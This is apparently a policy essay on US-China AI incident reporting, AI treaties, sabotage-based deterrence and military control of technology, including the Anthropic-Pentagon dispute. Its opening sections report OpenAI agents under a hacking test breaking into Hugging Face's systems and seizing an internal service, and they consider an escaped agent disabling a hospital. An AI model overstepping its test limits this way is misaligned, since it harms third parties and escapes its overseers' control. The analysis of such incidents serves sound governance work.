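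The hospital will probably notice first, and the activity will look like espionage. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. A spy would also explore a network cautiously. Carreira's team could rule out malice only after studying the records, and Chinese investigators might have to advise their leaders long before they had finished a similar study.

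The developer may know even less than the victim. Readers can use OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in to compare what happened with what the company could have told another government at the time.

| July 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Nothing |
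| 17 | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Nothing |
| 19 | A monitoring tool raised an alert inside OpenAI | Its agents were misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The two companies compared evidence | Its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI made the incident public | Its public account |

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by chance. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen login details and learned that it had already done so. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems nine days earlier. If they had been inside a Chinese hospital's systems instead, an American official who truthfully denied any knowledge on 15 July would have looked like a liar a week later.

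OpenAI had earlier chances to act. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed some weaknesses, but resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) listed several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

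A government cannot warn a rival about something its own companies have not reported. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the American standards agency, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from a formal report to a designated authority. The Chengdu case requires a quick formal report, because even a day is a long time for a hospital to be without its records. A California law of 2025 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury.

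Experts would set the threshold for a warning at different levels. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh propose covering events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The Chengdu break-in meets Chan's threshold and, if patients are in danger, probably theirs. The intrusion into the Australian health service probably meets neither, but it would meet Triolo's lower threshold of any unauthorised access.

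A low threshold for reporting incidents would give the staff too many minor intrusions to handle. But a threshold based only on damage would miss a harmless break-in at a missile base, which might alarm a government far more than a disabled hospital. Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes found no public statement of what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel agreed in September, or what either side should do after an alert.

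Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department send American messages with technical help from CAISI. On the Chinese side, they would pair the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. This arrangement should work for the Chengdu case, since CAISI already deals with the leading American developers.

Elmgren and Koh model their proposal on the American nuclear centre, where the deputy director is a military officer, but they would give the deputy's job to someone from CAISI. This would work less well if the AI agent had escaped from a Pentagon exercise. The State Department would have to ask the military what had happened before it could give an accurate account, and the military might not want to answer. A supporter of military safeguards would keep an officer as deputy, because an officer can find out. The Lawfare article recommends a hotline for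 both civilian and military AI, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

Either desk needs staff who understand the technology and are allowed to reply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds.

IAPS recommends a standard written template for the message, which could include the items on Qi's list: when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender is about the source, any signs of spoofing, and what the sender has done to contain it. For example, Washington might report that an AI agent under test in the United States had probably entered a hospital network in Chengdu between two stated times and that the company had stopped the test, and then list the addresses and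 accounts the agent had used.

This message does not name the model or explain how the agent got in. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws the software's maker did not yet know about, so a full explanation could have given a foreign intelligence service a working method of attack. But the hospital needs some technical detail to remove the intruder. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

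Suppose instead that China asks first, and Washington replies that no American system was involved. A government would say this whether or not it was true, so Beijing learns almost nothing from the denial alone. Another article in Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when there are no rules that others can use to name and shame the liar.

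Beijing could send Washington the addresses and accounts its investigators found and ask it to shut them down, without demanding a confession. Beijing could observe whether that happened. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their link in a similar way, when each found the same stolen login details and the same outside account in its own records. If the attack stops soon after the request, the hospital recovers and Beijing learns that someone in the United States could stop it, even if Washington admits nothing.

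The method has limits. A government can shut down one route and keep another open, or call a deliberate attack an accident and use the channel to gain time. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the cyber link to Moscow to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. Russia denied any interference, and the two governments had no way to settle the question over the link. Qi would therefore keep disputes about blame out of the channel, as would Elmgren and Koh.

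Rivals may occasionally help each other without any channel between them. The Chinese version of *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published by CISS, the Tsinghua centre behind the dialogue, cites reports that an open Chinese model helped contain the agents at Hugging Face. The model came from Zhipu, which Washington had blacklisted the year before.

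### When nobody answers

These measures depend on the other side replying. According to Elmgren and Koh, Beijing did not answer calls on the US-Chinese hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice. China did not use this link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

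Suspending military contacts is an attractive way for a government to show anger, because it gets attention and costs exporters nothing. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, and it agreed to resume them only when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run an AI channel, since military institutions may be especially sensitive to political shocks.

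Defenders can point out that China suspended climate talks at the same time as the military talks, so civilian status did not protect them. But the climate talks resumed within about three months, while the military talks took more than a year to resume, which supports Elmgren and Koh's recommendation.

A better answer is that some safeguards do not depend on a telephone. A captain can follow the 1972 rules even when the two governments are not speaking. A government can also send a written warning that an autonomous ship has malfunctioned, which is useful even if nobody acknowledges it. Habit may help too. In 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia stopped sending the notices required by its last nuclear treaty with the United States, but it said it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

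Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take some encouragement from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and get something useful from the meetings. In their proposed AI dialogue, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up incident notices and review incidents afterwards. It would have civilian and military subgroups, with the existing defence channels handling military AI in the physical world. Elmgren helped to write both proposals, and they are compatible, since civilians would handle an escaped commercial agent while officers would handle a drone that rams a ship.

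This division makes sense, because only the armed forces can explain what their own machines are doing. But it leaves the hardest problem to the institutions most likely to stop talking to each other. Armed forces can also abandon their own safeguards as easily as they adopt them. The Chinese essays from June praise a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. That same month, Trump ordered the department to update it.

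Military agreements between the United States and China have also worked less well than those between the United States and the Soviet Union. Besides the 1998 agreement, the American and Chinese governments signed rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet CNAS noted that incidents continued. The American and Soviet navies both patrolled far from home, so they faced the same risk of collision. Many US-Chinese encounters happen near China's coast, where Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to leave and has less interest in making their operations safer. AI accidents may be more like the Soviet case, since an escaped agent could come from either country and harm the other. Deliberate pressure with autonomous ships and drones would be different, and hotlines and rules for encounters cannot restrain a government that wants a confrontation.

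## The view that only checked limits or mutual threats will restrain rivals

A government that wants to win an AI race can sign an agreement and break it in secret. Some writers on AI therefore assume bad faith and rely either on limits that each side can check or on threats to sabotage a rival's project.

### The atomic plans of 1946

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, released a plan for controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had drawn it up with a small group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group rejected the idea of letting each country run its own nuclear plants under inspection, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Inspectors would have to guess what the plant's owners intended.

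The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority's monopoly would make the inspectors' job much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which would have plants on theirs.

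President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added penalties and insisted that no government could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic bombs and work out controls afterwards. He also wanted to keep the veto.

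Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. A fairer timetable might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

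### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

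The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and to the number of chips in one place.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
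| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Linking chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The draft's limits are strict enough that they would have banned DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the American export rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent about 750 at one site. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the banned level, but they would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a cheater could still carry out smaller unapproved runs.

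MIRI's draft also borrows, in effect, the main idea of 1946. It treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent.

Chip limits alone would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could in three years do work that takes 27 today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even so, the research ban is probably the hardest part to check, since a researcher can have a good idea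 without using a data centre.

An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body under it. MIRI would thus give a veto to the two powers that matter most, whereas Baruch wanted to take it away from the great powers. The council would also have to approve inspections of suspicious sites, so on the face of it Beijing could block an inspection in China and Washington one in the United States, though each would still have its own spies and satellites.

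Penalties would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, but governments could then disrupt a forbidden project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The United States and China together could probably stop a smaller country. But if one of them cheated, only the other would be strong enough to enforce the agreement, and it would have to threaten a nuclear-armed state.

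MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, set out the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that they argue far less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert it, or that governments must adopt one now.

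### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces the next systems.

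The letter does not set a limit or say who would enforce one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it also does not call for a stop or pause. These omissions probably helped the letter attract so many signatures from competing companies, since people who want a treaty like MIRI's could sign it alongside people who only want research on monitoring.

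*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the signatories' problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since any laboratory that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. The US government can already slow American companies. According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the US government cannot give such orders to Chinese developers, so slowing all frontier AI development requires China's agreement and some way to check that both countries are keeping it.

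### How likely detection has to be

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as a state expects to do worse by cheating than by keeping the agreement. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected, loses 30 if caught, and gets 0 if it keeps the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 25 per cent, so the state then does better by keeping the agreement.

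More generally, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A larger military prize therefore requires better detection:

| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if the other side detects it | Restraint pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 270 | 30 | 90% |

With a prize of 90, the penalty would have to rise to 270 to bring the threshold back to 25 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the military value of AI also disagree about treaties. Someone who expects AI to improve armies gradually can accept quite imperfect inspection, while someone who expects it to give the winner control of the world needs inspection that is almost certain to catch cheating.

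Other governments also have to punish the violations that inspectors find. If inspectors catch half of all violations and only four in ten of those are punished, a government that cheats faces a 20 per cent chance of punishment, and cheating is worthwhile even in the table's first case. Baruch opposed the veto for this reason.

Suspicion raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a state thinks its rival may be cheating, keeping the agreement might be worth less to it than 0. Suppose it is worth −5, because the state might find itself behind. The chance of detection then has to exceed 37.5 per cent, although neither the prize nor the penalty has changed.

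Inspectors could also deter a slow secret project but fail to deter a quick one, because they have less time to discover it. If they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project each month, they have a 72 per cent chance over a year but only 19 per cent over two months.

No one knows how large a military advantage the winner of an AI race would gain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts fear AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that fears of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

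As an alternative to better detection, states might try to reduce what a rival gains from getting ahead by making sure they can absorb an attack and carry on. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the United States' AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, without restricting technological progress. This approach avoids the need for inspections, but it does nothing to stop a developer in either country from losing control of its own system.

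### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would restrain each other even without a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

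Those who expect mutual threats to restrain rivals share Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would rather risk a confrontation than wait. They could also attack, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.

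A state might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then escalate to attacking its computers openly, bombing its data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are not close parallels to a contest between the United States and China. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built a nuclear arsenal despite the attacks.

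Critics doubt that either side would know when to attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually. If AI agents do a tenth of a laboratory's research this year, a fifth next year and half the year after that, no single step seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people, is a usable red line. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is. However, governments have had a long time to learn what counts as an attack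 on a power grid, and they have no such experience with automated research, which American laboratories have already begun to introduce in stages.

The red line may also come too late. MIRI warned that autonomous research might produce superintelligence before a rival could notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, this would take months or years. In the detection example, inspectors would probably find a project that lasted that long, but would probably miss a much faster one.

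A rival also has to be able to see what the other side is doing. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread training across many sites or put data centres underground. Even if a government finds a data centre, it may not be able to tell how capable the model inside is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that most laboratories have such poor security that foreign spies can learn what they are doing.

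Hendrycks and his co-authors also hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would remove it.

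Sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects without halting them, though it admits the sample is small.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, makes the more damaging objection that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. In the earlier calculation, the penalty may be no more than the money already spent. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 2, a state should keep going unless it thinks sabotage is more than 83 per cent likely to succeed.

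Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can help even if it does not stop the project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on defence and may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortifies its laboratories and refuses all talks, others learn that it wants to dominate them. These effects would slow a determined state, but rivals would probably have to threaten much more than its data centres to stop it.

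Attacking a rival's AI projects risks escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that laboratories may become much better at resisting cyberattacks, in which case deterrence would depend on missiles alone.

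According to a formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), comparing the AI race to nuclear deterrence is misleading. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because its enemy fears retaliation. If a first strike had a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy and failure meant a loss of 1,000, the gain from success would have to exceed 9,000 to make the attack worthwhile, ignoring the cost of the strike itself. In the AI race that the model describes, waiting does not protect a state, because it may lose everything, either to a rival that wins or to a rival that loses control of its system.

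Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. They blame the risk of war on the pursuit of superintelligence and argue that agreed steps of escalation would reduce that risk. But a state that must act in advance will often have poor information, and it has an incentive to strike while the other side's data centres are still vulnerable.

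*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores whether the United States could instead reassure its rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to trample them. This might keep a rival from attacking in desperation even if the United States stayed ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a country like Russia would believe such promises, and it is hard to see how a government could prove today what it would do with much greater power.

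### What these plans would mean for the armed forces

Checked limits would let foreign inspectors into places that armed forces want to keep closed. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities until engineers had developed reliable monitoring devices. The Pentagon now runs frontier models on classified networks. Even an inspector who saw only how busy the chips were might learn when a command was planning an operation. START inspectors could count missiles without learning how commanders meant to use them, and limits on AI would need verification methods that reveal as little about military plans.

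The draft would let the Pentagon keep the models it already has. But to tune one for military use using more than 10²² operations, it would need approval from a body whose decisions China can veto. Few generals would accept this unless the PLA faced the same rule and they could be confident that it was complying.

Security services would still be important in this system, because MIRI wants them to find hidden chips by tracing supplies and electricity use. But the military would have much less opportunity to direct frontier development, because little of that development would remain. The 1946 plan would have gone further by taking the most dangerous work away from national governments altogether.

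Deterrence by sabotage depends on security services from the beginning. Intelligence officers must watch foreign laboratories, cyber commands must prepare attacks on them, and missile forces may have to threaten them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this an advantage, because such agencies already spy on rivals and need little encouragement to prepare. Even a laboratory with no defence contracts would be a military target, so its managers would have good reason to ask their government for protection.

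Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. This advice conflicts with Trump's June memorandum, which told the security agencies to help companies guard their most advanced technology. It could also weaken AI security generally, since a data centre that is open to Chinese sabotage may be open to criminals too. Wildeford and Delaney describe the alternative, in which the United States fortifies its data centres, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a contest in sabotage without agreed rules. This approach would also tie AI laboratories much more closely to the armed forces.

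## Does institutional choice change how far the military shapes a technology?

If the armed forces take control of any technology that is useful enough in war, it should matter little which laws, contracts or agencies restrict them. Four American cases allow a rough test, because in each a government or company chose an arrangement that military leaders had opposed. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that such choices matter, since few inventions have had more military value.

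### The civilian commission that built the bombs

The US Army ran the wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission in charge of atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon instead. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five civilians, chaired by Lilienthal, led the new Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

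The commission owned the country's bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it. It needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, to build bombs, and only the president could order it to hand them to the armed forces. In 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody of the bombs, and Truman refused. For several years, the armed forces would have had to get any nuclear weapon from a civilian agency before using it.

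This barrier weakened as the armed forces argued that they might need the bombs quickly. Truman let the Air Force take nine to the Pacific in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile.

The commission did not keep the stockpile small either. The US stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, as the commission built what the armed forces said they needed. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and Truman overruled them in January 1950.

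The 1946 law therefore gave civilians ownership of the laboratories and, for a time, custody of the weapons, but the military still directed much of the work. The laboratories are still under civilian ownership, and the Department of Energy is responsible for building American warheads. If the government set up the national AI project that Aschenbrenner expected, Congress could also put it under civilian control, though the Pentagon might still choose most of its tasks.

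Civilian ownership did not make the Atomic Energy Commission more open to foreign partners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed such strict secrecy that the United States stopped sharing weapons knowledge even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. In 1958, Congress told NASA, also a civilian agency, to share its results as widely as it could.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

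On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, but Defence Secretary Melvin Laird supported giving them up. The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, and part of its research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer laboratory.

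Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the clearest case of a government taking a technology away from its own armed forces, and it came before any treaty required it. But the weapons were of doubtful military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Commanders found chemical weapons more useful, and Nixon restricted those less. He promised not to use lethal ones first but kept the stockpile, which the United States did not finish destroying until 2023.

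Even at home, not everyone followed his order. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small supply of shellfish toxin. The Soviet Union did not match American restraint, and its programme grew in secret.

Commanders do not see AI as a weapon of doubtful value, so a similar renunciation of all military AI is very unlikely. The case gives more hope for banning particular uses that officers distrust. For example, few generals want a language model to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

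### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began to help Project Maven pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

The Pentagon found other companies to do the work. Palantir became the main supplier, and American forces later used Claude through its platform. In 2024 Palantir won a contract of up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help officers find targets. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's original contract was reportedly worth about $9 million.

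Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much. It moved the work from a consumer company whose staff objected to it to a contractor that had built its business on military and intelligence work, which probably gave the Pentagon more influence over the product. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, since it was only company policy.

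### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Anthropic dispute is a better test than Maven, because Anthropic wanted to keep working for the Pentagon and the two sides disagreed only about terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which many commercial customers could not do, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

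In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei pointed to the gaps in surveillance law and argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the remaining restrictions.

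Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, and it could not change the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. The limits were promises by the Pentagon, which could probably have broken them without Anthropic knowing.

Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. If his account is right, he had good reason to object, since commanders would not want to call a supplier during a battle. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

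On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

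Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A bank with a Pentagon contract, for instance, could not have used Claude to answer customers' letters. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

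### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in a California district court and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the newer law directly.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
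| Court and date | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect in November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures the day after Amodei's public statement and attacked the company's ideology. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed how agencies could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin did not believe the government would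 have behaved this way if it had feared sabotage.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude during a war, and Anthropic could have shown that this was impossible. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested each model and decided when to install it, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

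Lin's third ground was the statute, Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she agreed that it could choose any supplier.

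Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His objection has some merit, but Lin had left the Pentagon an obvious remedy. She had said in an earlier ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, that the department "could just stop using Claude".

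The D.C. Circuit interpreted different statutory language. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something, however good its reasons. The majority noted that Claude had already refused some government requests. One known example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem.

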